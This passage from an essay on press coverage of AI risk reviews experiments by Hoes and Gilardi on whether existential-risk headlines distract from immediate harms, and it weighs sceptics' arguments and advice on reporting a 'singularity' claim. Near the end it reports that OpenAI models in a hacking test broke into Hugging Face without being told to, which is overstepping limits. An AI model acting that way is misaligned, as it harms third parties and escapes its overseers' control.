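| Study 3 | June | 4,800 Americans |

Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to make them consistent. People then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

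The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more likely to cause those harms than a catastrophe.

The one hint of distraction came in the second study, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, and it disappeared in the larger third study. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so you would expect three or four to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by luck even if the headlines had no effect.

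Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which is about as much as the data support. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomes the finding but objects to her description of existential risk as "sci-fi doom". She doesn't seem to have been hoping for this result, and any bias she had was probably against it.

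The experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines. Noema's complaint is partly about governments, which set up task forces on hypothetical future systems while labour protections fall out of date. Ministers and newspapers have limited time, so institutions might be distracted even if the public isn't. To find out, researchers would have to compare the time and money governments gave to each kind of risk before and after talk of superintelligence became common, rather than survey readers.

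None of these experiments used the word "singularity". They show how people react to fairly similar stories, about human-like machines and existential threats, but people might react differently to a claim that the singularity has *already happened*. They might conclude that it is too late to act, or that the danger can't be so bad if they hadn't noticed it.

### Rejecting the hype and the danger together

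The Hugging Face break-in was just as serious whether or not Altman was exaggerating. But the public hears about both together, so readers who decide that he was exaggerating may well conclude that there is nothing to worry about. TechCentral.ie's columnist says he tunes it all out when the rhetoric outweighs the facts, though he recognises that "this too is an error".

*Big bang, low bar* criticizes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI poses risks today. A week later, the Washington Post published an article that called existential risk from AI "purely hypothetical". A meltdown is also purely hypothetical at a nuclear power station that has never had one, but people still pay for safety systems to prevent it.

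Some sceptics reject the hype about AI but still take its dangers seriously. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, rejects the idea of superintelligence yet calls OpenAI's tests in the summer "reckless". Newport thinks that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way. Marcus doubts the singularity but also demands much more safety work. Both write about AI for a living, though, and there is no good evidence on how many ordinary readers make the same distinction.

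Being too sceptical also has drawbacks. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Bregman complains that many sceptics tried ChatGPT in 2023, saw it fail to write a good limerick and never used it again. He mostly blames journalists for reporting too little. By his account, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, no major news site put it on the front page. If he is right, the news can give readers too much about the singularity while underreporting what AI can already do.

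### Reporting such a claim accurately

Altman's remark was newsworthy, and an accurate report of it can be short. It should quote his words, mention that they were an aside on a podcast, and explain what he meant by "singularity" or point out that he didn't say. Near the top, it should include a researcher who disagrees and the reason, because readers can't tell what the dispute is about from "some experts disagree" alone. It should also tell readers what Altman stands to gain.

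If the report mentions the break-in, it should make people the subject of some of the sentences: who set the task, who left the safeguards off, and who failed to notice. It should also include what the agents did that nobody had asked for, since leaving that out would mislead readers in the other direction. A reporter could have fitted most of this into a few sentences in July:

Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI sells AI models, said on a podcast that we are "in the singularity", but did not define the word. It often means a point where AI changes the world too fast for people to predict or control. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, says we have not reached it because AI is not yet rapidly designing its own successors. Separately, OpenAI disclosed last week that its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a hacking test. OpenAI had set the test and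 switched off some safeguards, but nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI took days to notice and has since shut the models down.
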